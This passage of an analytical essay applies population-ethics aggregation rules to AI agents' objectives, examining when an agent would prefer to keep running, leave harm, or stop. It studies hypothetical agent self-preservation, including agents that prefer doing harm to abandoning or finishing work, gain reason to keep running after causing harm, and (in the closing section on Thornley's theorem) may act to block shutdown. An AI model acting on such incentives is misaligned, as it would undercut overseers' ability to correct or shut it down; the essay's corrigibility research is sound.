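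A longer future doesn't reduce the weight of a loss that the agent takes now. If the next step bears a one-off loss and all others are worth 10, the agent will accept a loss of up to 100 for an endless future, and almost as much for a thousand steps. This limit never falls as the agent gets older. The agent will accept much larger losses if it can postpone them, up to about 19,400 for a delay of fifty steps.

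A good step at the end of a run always adds value, so the agent never refuses to continue merely because its future is worse than its past. But a good step placed earlier can lower the run's value by delaying better ones. For example, adding a step worth 1 before two steps worth 10 each lowers the value from 19 to 18.1, the same loss as under the rank-discounted rule.

Discounting also affects what the agent does while it runs. With k = 0.9, it would choose a step worth 10 now over one worth 1,900 fifty steps later. It prefers to have its best steps first and decline afterwards, although Velleman thinks most people would judge an improving life better. Ramsey's complaint is partly about fairness between generations, which is not an issue within a single run, but it is still unclear why a good step should be worth less because it comes late. A k closer to 1 makes the agent more patient but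 raises the loss it will accept to continue. With k = 0.99, a step fifty steps away keeps 61 per cent of its value, and the largest acceptable loss on the next step rises from 100 to 1,000.

### The rules compared

The table uses k = 0.9 for every rule that needs a k. The last column gives the largest one-off loss that an agent who has had fifty steps at 10 would accept in return for an endless future at 10. For exponential discounting, the loss falls on the next step. The figure for geometrism is 10.5 because the rule gives the worst bad step full weight, so the agent will accept a drop from 10 to about −0.5 for one step, but nothing worse.

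| Rule | Is the gain at constant quality limited? | Does the gain shrink with age? | When does the agent refuse a good step? | Does order matter? | Largest one-off loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | No | No | Never | No | No limit |
| Averaging | There is no gain | There is no gain | When it is below the mean | No | None |
| Number-dampened, square root | No | Each step adds less, but the total gain stays unlimited | When it is below about half the mean | No | No limit |
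| Number-dampened, geometric | Yes | Yes, but a better future always offers a substantial gain | When it is below a break-even value that approaches the mean | No | No limit |
| Geometrism | Yes | Yes, but a better future always offers a substantial gain | Never | No | 10.5 |
| Rank-discounted | Yes | Yes, even if the future is better | When it is too far below the run's better steps, and eventually when it is only slightly below them | No | 0.5 |
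| Exponential discounting | Yes | No, as judged from the current step | Never, if it comes at the end | Yes | 100 |

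## Which steps enter the count, and where is zero?

The calculations so far count every step since the start of the run and none after shutdown. They also take the length of a step and the position of zero as given. If we change any of these choices, the same formula can give the agent a much stronger reason to continue, or a reason to stop at once.

### Hudson's hermit

If past steps count, the agent's decision depends on things it can no longer change. Hudson objected to this kind of dependence in averaging and in Hurka's compromise. In Sider's retelling, somebody can create a hermit who would have a life worth living and never interact with anyone. Creating the hermit would affect nobody else, and the creator has nothing better to do.

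On the average view, it is wrong to create the hermit if there were a great many ancient Egyptians and they lived much better than he would, because he lowers the average, but right if their lives were wretched, because he raises it. Sider agrees with Hudson that it is absurd for the answer to depend on the ancient Egyptians. Hurka's rule has the same problem, because whenever adding a happy person makes the world worse, we could reverse the verdict by supposing that enough people in the distant past had terrible lives.

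Hudson says the compromise faces "almost all the objections which are fatal to Average utilitarianism, and more besides". One addition is easy to find. Under averaging, a newcomer's effect is good or bad depending only on the mean of everyone else's well-being, but under a number-dampened rule it also depends on how many others there are. With k = 0.9, a step worth 6 improves a run that has had ten steps at 10, but worsens one that has had twenty. (Sider's geometrism avoids the original objection, since adding a good life is always an improvement.)

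Suppose two copies of the same system each face ten more steps at 5 and differ only in their logs. The first copy has had fifty steps at 10, and the second has had fifty at 2. Continuing would lower the value of the first run from 99.5 to 91.5, so the first copy prefers to stop. It would raise the value of the second run from 19.9 to 25.0, so the second copy prefers to continue.

This is less damaging for a designed objective than for a moral theory. A moral theory is supposed to explain what makes acts right, so it fails if it relies on something irrelevant. A designed objective only has to produce good behaviour, and it can be sensible for a machine's log to affect when it stops. For example, a machine that has to pack a thousand boxes should stop sooner if it has already packed nine hundred. The past steps are also part of the run the agent is evaluating, whereas the Egyptians have no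 connection with the hermit.

But the box-packer's log matters because it shows how much work is left. In our example, both copies have the same work left, but only the one with the worse record wants to carry on. It is hard to see why a designer would want that. It also makes testing harder, because we can't predict much about what a copy will do after fifty good steps from its willingness to do mediocre work when it is new.

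### Leaving out the past

The obvious remedy is to count only future steps. Tarsney and Thomas discuss the equivalent for populations, which Nick Bostrom called a *causal domain restriction*. Under this restriction, an agent applies its theory of value only to the part of the world it can still affect. They object that this gives up the appealing idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. A designer might not mind giving up the equivalent idea for a single run, that the agent has reason to make the run as a whole better.

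The effect on the agent's incentive is more serious. If past steps don't count, the gain from continuing no longer shrinks as the agent ages. An agent with endless steps at 10 ahead of it always has 100 to gain, whether it has run for fifty steps or fifty million.

The limit on what the agent will sacrifice also disappears if it ignores its past. If stopping leaves an empty future worth 0, continuing for N steps is better whenever f(N) times their mean is above 0, which is true whenever their sum is above 0. So when the agent chooses between stopping and one particular future, it decides exactly as a summing agent would. After 50 steps at 10, an agent that counts its past will accept a one-off loss of about 54 in exchange for 1,000 more steps at 10, while one that ignores its past will accept a loss of almost 10,000.

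Plans can also become inconsistent over time. The agent that can have ten steps at 10 followed by any number at 9.5 initially plans to stop at step 64. But after the ten better steps, all its remaining steps are equally good. If it then counts only those, each one adds value, and it never wants to stop.

In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, two agents with the same theory and the same information reach an outcome that both agree is worse than another they could have reached. Each agent wants to maximise the average well-being of people in its own future. The first can create either one person at level 0 who dies before the second agent chooses, or one person at −1 who lives after that choice. The second can then create either three people at 5 or one at 6.

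If the first agent chooses the person at 0, the second will ignore that person and choose the single life at 6, so the first agent gets an average of 3. If the first agent chooses the person at −1, the second will create the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average is 3.5. The first agent therefore creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 for the first agent and 5 for the second.

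Tarsney and Thomas note that a single agent could face the same problem at different times, and might avoid it by resolutely sticking to its plan. An agent that discounts exponentially avoids the problem without such resolve, because its past never affects how it ranks futures.

A designer could also restart the count with each new job. The reason to continue would then weaken during a job, as before, but return to full strength at the start of the next one.

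### A long past

If the whole past does count, it eventually becomes very large compared with the futures the agent is choosing between. Tarsney and Thomas's result about background populations then applies, and it is easy to derive for averaging. Suppose an agent has had n steps with a mean of m, and a possible future has L steps whose values exceed m by a total of S. The mean of the longer run is

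m + S/(n + L).

When n is much larger than L for every option, the denominators are nearly equal, so the agent prefers the future with the largest S.

For example, let m be 10 and suppose the agent can have either a hundred steps at 11 or ten steps at 19. The hundred steps exceed the past mean by 100 in total, and the ten steps exceed it by 90. An averaging agent that has had fewer than 800 steps prefers the ten, since they raise the mean more. At 800 the options are equal, because 100/900 = 90/810, and above 800 the agent prefers the hundred.

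Tarsney and Thomas give a general formula for this threshold under averaging. They also prove that the same threshold is large enough for any bounded, concave f if plain summing favours the same option as the sum of (step value − m). Our example meets this condition because the hundred steps have the larger total, so a number-dampened agent with more than 800 past steps prefers them whatever k is.

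With k = 0.9, a young agent prefers the short, excellent future, and an old one prefers the long future that is only slightly better than its past. For an agent that has already had a million steps at 10, 2,000 more steps at 11 are worth almost exactly twice as much as 1,000. The result also covers how much better one option is than another, so it applies to risky choices. The old agent is nearly indifferent between 1,000 such steps for certain and an even chance of 2,000 or none.

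How soon an agent reaches this stage depends on which steps the rule includes. Tarsney and Thomas argue that populations have probably reached it already, since at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10^10 people alive today. A new agent has no past, so it starts without a background. But if a designer counted the steps of every copy of a system together, a new copy would begin with the priorities of a very old agent.

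Future steps can be part of the background too. If an agent will certainly have another thousand steps at 10 before anyone can shut it down, those steps affect its choice just as a thousand past steps would. So an agent that ignores its past can still have a large background.

The rank-discounted rule is an exception. With a large background, it gives overwhelming priority to whichever affected lives are worse off. If we adapt one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples to a run with k = 0.9, an agent that has had 86 steps at 100 prefers two more steps at 99 to one at 98 and one at 1,000.

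They also show that the rule implies what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. In some circumstances, adding one life slightly worse than the best background life makes things so much worse that no number of added lives, each better than any background life, could make up for it. They say this "seems crazy to us".

### Steps after shutdown

Counting steps after shutdown removes the dampening completely, even if each of those steps is worth zero. If the count always runs to a fixed horizon of H steps, then every run has H steps, however early the agent shuts down. The value of a run is then the sum of its step values multiplied by the constant f(H)/H, so runs are ranked just as they would be by summing. With H = 1,000 and k = 0.9, each step worth 10 adds 0.1 to the value of the run, whether it is the first or the nine-hundredth. If there is no horizon, the mean of every finite run is zero, so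 the rule values them all equally.

Someone who builds such an agent could easily make this mistake, because adding zeros is a standard convention in reinforcement learning. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that the usual way to represent the end of a task is a special state that the agent never leaves, where it receives zero reward forever. This works for sums, because adding zero leaves a sum unchanged, but not for a mean, so they let the sequence of rewards end instead.

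Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that the convention is correct for an agent that maximises expected total reward, with any discounting by date. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions, and they show that, for this kind of agent, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with zero reward. The proof depends on adding up rewards, so it does not support using the convention with f(n) × m.

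The extra zeros don't change the value of the run under exponential discounting, because they come at the end, or under geometrism, because they rank below all the good steps. Under the rank-discounted rule, the zeros are the worst steps and so take the largest weights. Each additional good step replaces a zero and moves all the other good steps to a larger weight. With k = 0.9, the agent's reason to continue therefore grows by a ninth with every step. If every good step is worth 10, the last step before the horizon adds 10 to the value of the run, while the step fifty places earlier adds only 0.05.

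### The clock

Population ethics can usually take its units for granted, because redescribing a population doesn't change how many people are in it. Even there, some philosophers want to adjust the count. Tarsney and Thomas discuss Shelly Kagan's suggestion that a mouse might count as a fiftieth of a person, and they say that weighting animals by lifespan seems particularly natural if stages of lives are what ultimately matter. The number of time-steps in a run, however, depends on how the run is divided, so an engineer can double it by making each step half as long.

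Changing the length of a time-step can reverse a ranking. With k = 0.9, ten steps at 7 are worth 45.6 and five steps at 10 are worth 41.0. If we split every step in two, and each half is as good as the original while it lasts, the twenty half-steps at 7 are worth 61.5 and the ten at 10 are worth 65.1. The shorter run is now better, though only the units have changed.

If a step's value measures an *amount*, such as the work done during it, each half-step has only half the value. The sum then stays the same, but the value of the run still changes. It falls by about a fifth when five steps at 10 become ten at 5, and by about half when fifty steps at 10 become a hundred at 5.

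The solution is to make f depend on duration. We can let n be the time the agent has run and m its average value per unit of time. If someone then halves the length of each step, k has to change from 0.9 to its square root, about 0.949, to keep the dampening over any period the same.

A designer still has to choose what n counts. If n counts actions and step values measure work, the agent gains by combining its actions into fewer, larger ones. Fifty actions worth 10 each have a value of 99.5, while the same work done in twenty-five actions worth 20 each has a value of 185.6. Measuring n in hours prevents this, but then the designer must decide whether idle time counts. If it counts and is worth zero, adding five idle steps to a run of fifty steps worth 10 each lowers the run's value from 99.5 to 90.6. The agent would then rather be shut down than wait, unless it expects good enough work afterwards.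 If idle time doesn't count, waiting doesn't lower the value.

### The zero point

The neutral level for lives does not depend on anyone's choice of scale, but the zero for steps in an agent's run may be just a number that a designer picked.

Adding a constant b to every step value adds b × f(n) to the value of the run. This doesn't change the ranking of runs of the same length, but it favours longer runs if b is positive and shorter ones if b is negative. With k = 0.9, fifty steps at 8 are worth 79.6 and ten at 10 are worth 65.1. If we subtract 6 from every step, the values become 19.9 and 26.1, so the shorter run is now better. Summing has this problem more strongly, because the added term is b × n, which grows without limit as n increases. Only averaging always preserves the ranking, because every run's mean changes by b.

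Martin and colleagues study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment, and a related agent that knows its environment from the start. They prove that if rewards are never negative, the second agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as something better than zero is available. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes it.

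Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, turns the first agent into the second. If the agent could never die, this change would leave its choices the same. But death has an implicit reward of zero, which doesn't shift with the other rewards. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best possible outcome when they range from −1 to 0.

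Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to make an agent terminate itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, though they concede that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of doing its work. A number-dampened agent that had taken no steps would likewise prefer not to start if all its possible steps were negative.

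As a number-dampened agent gets older, the position of zero matters less to its decision about whether to take one more step. After ten steps worth 10 each, the break-even value for the next step is 4.4. Adding 10 to every step value lowers this to −1.2 on the original scale, so the agent now accepts some steps that it previously counted as bad. After fifty steps, the same change only lowers the break-even value from 9.74 to 9.47, because an old agent in practice compares new steps with its own past mean, m, rather than with the designer's zero.

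For a young agent, the designer needs a reason to put zero in a particular place. If step values measure useful work, a natural choice is to set zero at the value of whatever would happen if the agent were off, including what somebody else could do with its hardware. A step then has positive value only if running the agent is better than not running it. This is easier to justify than shifting the scale until the agent stops at a convenient time, but somebody has to estimate what the alternative would be worth.

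### Keeping the count

An agent that follows a number-dampened rule needs to know how many steps it has had and what they add up to. If it has had n steps with a total of T, and the next is worth x, a designer can reward it for that step with the change in the value of the run:

f(n + 1) × (T + x)/(n + 1) − f(n) × T/n.

The first step has nothing before it, so its reward is x. When we add the rewards, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the whole run remains. An ordinary learning method that maximises total reward will then maximise f(n) × m, as long as it doesn't discount the rewards by date.

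In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) develop this method for a wide range of objectives. They add a summary of past rewards to what the agent observes and prove that the agent's expected total reward then equals the expected value of the original objective. They also show that a fixed-size summary is enough for any function of the number of steps and the sum of their values. The number-dampened rule is such a function, although they don't mention it.

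They do list a rule that multiplies the sum by a factor that shrinks with length, and suggest it for tasks where long runs are undesirable. This goes further than any variable-value view. If each new step multiplies the factor by 0.9 and every step is worth 10, the value of the run rises until nine steps, is the same at ten, and then falls towards zero. Beyond ten steps, the corresponding f(n) falls as n grows, which Ng's form doesn't allow, so the agent would have a reason to stop even if every further step were as good as the first.

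With the reward above, the agent that has had ten steps at 10 receives about 3.17 for its first step at 9.5. It receives 0.03 for the same quality of work at step 51, and slightly less than zero at step 65. If n stops increasing at shutdown, the value of the run no longer changes and the reward is zero, so the standard convention of treating shutdown as a permanent zero-reward state is safe here.

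The late rewards are so small that a learning system might have trouble finding the best stopping point. If a designer calculated these rewards and then added a bonus of 0.01 per step, the bonus would outweigh every loss after step 64. The agent would then have an incentive to run forever, because its total reward would keep growing without limit as it ran.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reward to train agents from fixed sets of recorded data. The paper deals with several objectives at once, but its explanation of why agents need their history also applies here. When the value of a run is not a linear function of its rewards, the best action in a given situation can depend on what the agent has already received. The history is unnecessary if the function is linear, as in plain summing. The rewards already received, which play the role of Hudson's Egyptians,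 are thus an extra input that the agent needs to choose well.

Some methods don't add this input. Tang and colleagues work backwards from the end of a run and calculate its mean reward from the number and sum of the remaining rewards, without adding the past to what the agent observes. A programmer could, without noticing, build an agent that uses such a mean to compare its options afresh at each step. That agent would count only future steps, and its plans could become inconsistent in the way described above.

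The designer must also decide whether to apply the rule to each run separately or to averages over many runs. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have ten or ninety steps, each worth 10. Its expected length is fifty steps, and a run of that length is worth 99.5. But the two possible runs are worth 65.1 and 100.0, so their expected value is 82.6. Nägele and colleagues' method maximises the expected value of the runs, which is the relevant quantity if we care about how each run goes.

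An agent whose choices depend on past rewards also needs a way to keep measuring the value of its steps. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that this remains true after training ends. An ordinary agent can then work without rewards, but this one needs the reward signal or a substitute for as long as it runs. Providing the signal is simple in a video game but may be expensive for a robot whose trainers used motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras to judge its work.

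Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards, but they show that an agent trained with real rewards can do badly when it has to rely on estimates. In their example, an agent scores 4 in every run when it sees the real rewards, but averages 2 when it follows the same policy with estimates. An agent trained on the estimates from the start can score 3.

Our two copies with different pasts would have a similar problem if they lost their logs. If each assumed its past steps had been worth 6, halfway between the true figures of 10 and 2, both would refuse ten more steps at 5. The first copy would be right to refuse, but the second would miss an improvement from 19.9 to 25.0.

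## How do these rules treat harmful steps?

In almost all the calculations so far, every step has had a positive value. But steps can also be harmful, and we need to know how they count under a rule that limits how much good steps can add.

### Preferring one bad step to fifty good ones

Averaging implies the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones even when nobody else is affected. Arrhenius (2000) shows in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that Ng's rule implies it too. With k = 0.9 and one person at 100, adding two people at 1 brings the value to about 92, while adding one person at −1 brings it to about 94.

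The rule can rank adding one harmful step above adding many steps of positive value. After 50 steps at 10, a run is worth 99.5. Adding one step at −5 lowers this to 96.6, while adding fifty steps at 1 lowers it to 55.0. Adding just two steps at 1, or 26 steps at 9, is also worse than adding the harmful step. The harm can be much larger, since the rule ranks a single step at −218 above fifty steps at 1.

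After fifty steps, f has almost stopped growing, so further steps affect the value almost entirely by changing the mean. The step at −5 is 15 below the past mean of 10 and lowers the mean to 9.7 over 51 steps. The fifty steps at 1 are each only 9 below the past mean, but their combined shortfall of 450 lowers the mean to 5.5 over 100 steps.

A larger k only delays the problem. With k = 0.99, the rule still ranks the step at −5 above the fifty at 1, by 389 to 349. With k = 0.999, it ranks the fifty good steps higher, but after 1,000 steps at 10 it would again rank one step at −5 above a thousand at 1.

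This is a serious problem for a theory of how good populations are, because the theory has to rank the two additions even if adding nobody would be better than either. An agent often has the third option, which is to stop. If the mean of its run is positive, a step below zero lowers the value of the run, so an agent that can stop without penalty would rather stop than end its run with a harmful step.

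The preference can still affect what the agent does if stopping is harmful. Suppose that after 50 steps at 10, the agent can either finish a job, which takes 50 more steps at 9, or abandon it at once and leave a mess, which counts as one step at −5. Finishing gives a value of 95.0 and leaving the mess gives 96.6, so the agent does harm to avoid 50 steps of very good work. A summing agent would finish the job, since that gives a total of 950 instead of 495.

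Some people may not mind this ranking when steps measure achievement. A novelist with fifty fine books and one terrible one may well have had a better career than one with the same fifty fine books and fifty potboilers. The ranking is much harder to accept if a step at −5 means somebody is in pain.

### Why another formula doesn't help

Bossert and colleagues prove that the problem affects a much larger class of rules, which they call *generalized variable-value principles*, so it doesn't depend on Ng's geometric series or even on using the mean. A rule belongs to the class if it assigns the value f(n) × (a − γ) to n people who all live at level a, where f is positive and never falls as n grows, and γ is a fixed reference level. Hurka's and Ng's rules have γ = 0. The definition leaves open how a rule should value populations with inequality.

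They need a further assumption, the *limit property*, to reach any conclusion about adding one bad life to many good ones. Suppose we start with any population and keep adding people with the same level of well-being. The limit property requires that, after enough additions, the result is no better than if everyone were slightly above that level, and no worse than if everyone were slightly below it. So a few unusual lives hardly matter in a very large population whose other members are all equally well off.

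Their main theorem is that any rule in the class implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it has the limit property and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. When γ is zero or negative, a rule in the class avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if f is bounded.

1. Start with a large population at a high level and add one bad life. By the limit property, the result is at least as good as if everyone were slightly below the high level.
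2. Add instead a huge number of people at a low positive level. By the limit property, the result is no better than if everyone were slightly above the low level.
3. The original population is large enough to bring f close to its ceiling, so the extra size of the second population can't make up for its lower level. Adding the one bad life is therefore better.

In our example, the run with the harmful step is worth 96.6, the same as 51 steps at about 9.7. If we instead add ten thousand steps at 1 to the original fifty, the mean is less than 1.05. Since f can't exceed 10, that run is worth less than 10.5.

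If γ is positive, f need not be bounded, because lives below γ count against a population. Critical-level utilitarianism is the standard example. With a critical level of 2, our 50 steps at 10 are worth 8 each, or 400 in total. Adding the step at −5 subtracts 7 and leaves 393, while adding fifty steps at 1 subtracts 50 and leaves 350, so the rule again ranks adding the harmful step higher.

This rule also implies what Arrhenius calls the *Strong Sadistic Conclusion*, that a population of people with bad lives can be better than one whose members all have good lives. An agent with no past would prefer a run of one step at −5, worth −7, to a run of eight steps at 1, worth −8. The number-dampened rule avoids this conclusion because f(n) × m always has the same sign as m. Greaves points out that if defenders of a critical level set it low, enough lives just above it can still outweigh any number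 of excellent ones, and if they set it high, the Sadistic Conclusion becomes harder to accept.

Replacing the mean with the median also fails. Bossert and colleagues show that the rule f(n) × median has the limit property, so the theorem applies to it too. In our example it does worse than the mean. Adding one step at −5 leaves the median at 10 and raises f slightly, so the harmful step increases the value of the run from 99.48 to 99.54.

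A companion theorem replaces the Sadistic Conclusion with Mere Addition. Under any rule in the class that has the limit property and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, adding good lives sometimes makes things worse. Bossert and colleagues say that this is essentially an earlier result by Blackorby and others. The proof for steps starts with fifty steps at 10, which are worth 99.5. Any number of steps at 2 is worth at most 20. If we add enough steps at 1 to the fifty, the limit property makes the result no better than if every step were worth 1.1. A run of steps at 1.1 is worth less than 20, so adding good steps has made the original run worse.

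### How geometrism escapes

Under geometrism, a good step always raises a run's value, and Sider proves that a bad one always lowers it. The rule therefore can't prefer adding bad steps to adding good ones. In our example, adding the step at −5 lowers the run's value from 99.48 to 94.48, while adding the fifty steps at 1 instead raises it to 99.54.

Geometrism belongs to the class that Bossert and colleagues study and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so it must lack the limit property. Suppose a run has one step at 20, followed by more and more steps at 10. The limit property requires that this run, once long enough, be no better than a run of the same length with every step at 10.1. But under geometrism the best step keeps its full weight of 1 however many others follow. With k = 0.9, the run's value approaches 20 + 90 = 110, and the run stays better than one of the same length with every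 step at 10.9.

Giving up the limit property isn't enough to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. The rank-discounted rule also lacks that property, because a few bad steps keep the largest weights however many better ones come after them, yet Bossert and colleagues show that it still implies this conclusion. In our example, adding the step at −5 leaves a value of 84.5, while adding the fifty steps at 1 leaves only 10.5. Those fifty steps get the largest weights and reduce the combined contribution of the fifty excellent ones from 99.5 to about 0.5.

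Arrhenius has a related theorem that does not depend on any particular form of rule. He shows that a rule must violate at least one of these conditions:

- If two populations have the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the happier population is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
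- For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same total number of people with barely good lives.
- The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, and the *Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion*, on which an equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total.

Geometrism avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. A rule based only on the worst step also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but it violates the third condition. An agent following that rule would give up any number of excellent steps to avoid one slightly bad step.

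One could respond to the theorem without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. One option is to accept the Sadistic Conclusion, and Arrhenius notes that Erik Carlson has questioned whether it is really unacceptable. Another is to reject the theorem's assumption that any two populations are comparable, and say that for some pairs, neither population is better and they are not equally good. Arrhenius doubts that this will work for a theory on which only well-being matters, because it is unclear why a population with excellent lives and one with barely good lives should be incomparable. An agent's preferences don't have to follow from such a theory, so a designer has more freedom to leave some runs unranked.

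### When the past is bad

Besides the Sadistic Conclusion, which compares two additions, Arrhenius shows that Ng's rule can rank adding bad lives above adding nobody. If everyone already has a terrible life, adding people whose lives are bad but less terrible raises the average. Parfit rejected the average view because of a similar case, which he called Hell Three. Most people in Hell Three have lives much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them truthfully promise that any children the victims have will suffer slightly less. The average view implies that the victims ought to have the children. Arrhenius takes this as a reason to doubt Ng's claim that Theory X′ satisfies everything Parfit wanted except Mere Addition.

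With k = 0.9, a run of 50 steps at −10 is worth −99.5, and adding a step at −5 raises its value to −98.6. A step at −5 counts as an improvement after any run of at least twelve steps at −10. After fifty such steps, the break-even value is −9.74, so even a step at −9.7 counts as a slight improvement.

This result is worse for an agent than the Sadistic Conclusion, because being able to stop does not help. If the agent with 50 steps at −10 can only continue at −5, the value of its run rises towards −50 the longer it runs, so it prefers to do harm forever. A summing agent would stop at once. An agent can get into this position without having done anything terrible. If its designer expressed every reward as a penalty, all its steps have negative values, and it will keep running as long as it expects the penalties to be smaller than before.

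Geometrism does not have this problem, since every bad step lowers the value of the run. But under geometrism each further bad step of the same kind does less damage. The first step at −10 costs 10, the second costs 9, and the fifty-first costs about 0.05. An endless series of them can't cost more than 100. (The number-dampened rule gives the same figures for a run in which every step is worth −10.)

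Arrhenius credits Krister Bykvist with an objection based on this ceiling. It involves a world full of people whose lives are equally hellish, filled with illness and pain, to which we could add one more person with an equally hellish life and one with a life barely worth living. Geometrism gives the extra hellish life almost no weight because there are already so many, but it gives the barely good life full weight because it is the only good one. It therefore implies that adding both people is better than adding neither.

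The objection is at least as strong for steps. After 50 steps at −10, an agent that follows geometrism would accept another step at −10, which would lower the total value by 0.05, to get a step worth 0.1. It would even choose to alternate between such steps forever, because the good steps would add 1 in total and the bad ones would subtract about 0.5.

The objection is even stronger if a step's value reflects harm to other people. Whoever suffers at the fifty-first harmful step suffers just as much as whoever suffered at the first, whatever the agent's record. This is true even if an agent with fifty excellent steps has arguably already achieved most of what matters for its own run.

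### Diluting a harm

A harmful step can also increase how much an agent gains by continuing. Suppose an agent has had 50 steps worth 10 each, then one worth −100. Under the number-dampened rule with k = 0.9, its run is worth 78.1. If it continues forever with steps worth 10, the mean rises towards 10 and the run's value towards 100, a gain of almost 22. An agent whose first 51 steps were all worth 10 would gain less than 0.5 by continuing in the same way.

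More good steps neither repair the harm nor make it less bad, but they reduce its effect on the mean, so doing harm gives the agent a new reason to keep running. Geometrism and the rank-discounted rule avoid this, because continuing at 10 adds about 0.5 whether the fifty-first step was worth −100 or 10. Summing avoids it too, since each further step adds 10 in either case. This dilution matters more in an agent than in a theory of value, because the agent's reason to continue is strongest just when somebody might want to switch it off.

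However, dilution doesn't make an old number-dampened agent careless about harm in general. After a million steps at 10, a step at −5 lowers the value of the run by only about 0.00015, but the good done by any other step has shrunk in the same proportion. When two options have the same length, the agent compares their totals, so it won't accept a harm of 15 for a benefit of 14. Under geometrism, by contrast, how much good it takes to outweigh a harm depends on how many goods and harms there have been.

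### Dampening only the good steps

Parfit thought that the badness of extra suffering should never diminish. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, he argued that adding a person whose life is full of unbearable suffering is just as bad however many people there already are. Every dampened rule discussed so far violates this principle in some cases. The obvious repair is to dampen the good steps and add up the harms in full.

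Parfit considered a view, which he attributed mainly to Peter Singer, on which extra people add less and less value if they live at the same time, but extra generations keep their full value. If the badness of bad lives does not diminish, this view leads to what Parfit called the *Absurd Conclusion*. In one outcome, an enormous number of people live in a single century. Nearly all of them are much better off than most people today, but one in ten billion has a life not worth living. In another outcome, the same number of people have the same lives, spread over ten billion centuries. The view implies that the first outcome would be very bad and the second very good. In the single century, the value of the good lives reaches a limit while the bad lives continue to add up. When the lives are spread out, the good lives in one century barely reduce the value of those in another.

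In a similar case for steps, there are 99 steps with a value of 10 for every one with a value of −10. If a rule dampens only the good steps, with k = 0.9, their combined value levels off at 100, while each bad step subtracts 10. The table shows what happens in longer runs with the same mix of steps.

| Rule | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | 980 | 9,800 | 98,000 |
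| Number-dampened | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Geometrism | 90.0 | 34.9 | 0.003 |
| Rank-discounted | 80.0 | −30.3 | −100.0 |
| Only good steps dampened | 90.0 | 0 | −900 |

If we dampen only the good steps, the run's value turns negative after about 1,000 steps. But if we divide 10,000 such steps into a hundred separate runs of 100 and add up their values, the total is about 9,000 instead of −900, even though only the boundaries between runs have changed.

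Beard and Kaczmarek consider the reply that the absurdity comes from treating space and time differently. The value of good lives could then diminish with the total number of people, wherever and whenever they live. They object that this leads to another absurd conclusion, since adding more groups with the same mixture of lives could turn a very good population into a very bad one. Life on Earth might be good despite the suffering it contains, but it would be bad if there were also life on many other planets, even if life on each was just as good.

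As the table shows, this objection also applies to some rules that dampen harms. Under the rank-discounted rule, the run's value is already negative after 700 steps. Under geometrism, it approaches zero, and if the bad steps were worth −11 instead of −10, it would turn negative after 2,300 steps. The number-dampened rule avoids this objection because repeating the same mixture leaves the mean unchanged and never lowers f. This works only because good steps offset bad ones in a single average, which also allows harm to be diluted.

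Parfit himself responded by no longer reducing the value of additional good lives. On his *Simple View*, each life worth living is good in itself, and this goodness neither diminishes nor has an upper limit. Beard and Kaczmarek note that this makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. To avoid it, one must deny that enough slightly good lives always contribute more than a given number of much better ones, as Kraut does for the pleasures of an oyster. Applied to steps, the Simple View would restore the full value of every good step, and the agent's reason to continue would again have no limit.

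The Absurd Conclusion is a strong objection to a theory of how good populations are, but a designer might want an agent to behave this way. Suppose each further step has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −10. An agent that dampens only good steps will stop after 44 of them, because the next good step would add less than the expected harm of 0.1. A summing agent would never stop, since each step has an expected value of 9.8. Dampening good steps while counting harms in full therefore gives an agent a reason to stop whenever continuing carries a steady risk.

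The designer would have to prevent the agent from repeatedly starting new runs, because each one would restore the value of its good steps. The agent would also give up much useful work even when the risk was tiny. If the chance of harm were one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would stop after 88 good steps instead of 44.

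## Would an agent with a limited reason to continue accept being shut down?

A dampened rule can make an agent's reason to continue very small, but even the smallest reason may lead an agent to stop somebody from switching it off if it can. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem to this effect in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains the theorem and then criticises it.

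### Thornley's theorem

Suppose somebody may press a button that shuts an agent down. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers gambles that give the better prospect a higher chance.
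4. Moving probability between prospects that it regards as equally good makes no difference to it.
5. It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
6. It doesn't care what it has done to the button, only about what happens as a result.

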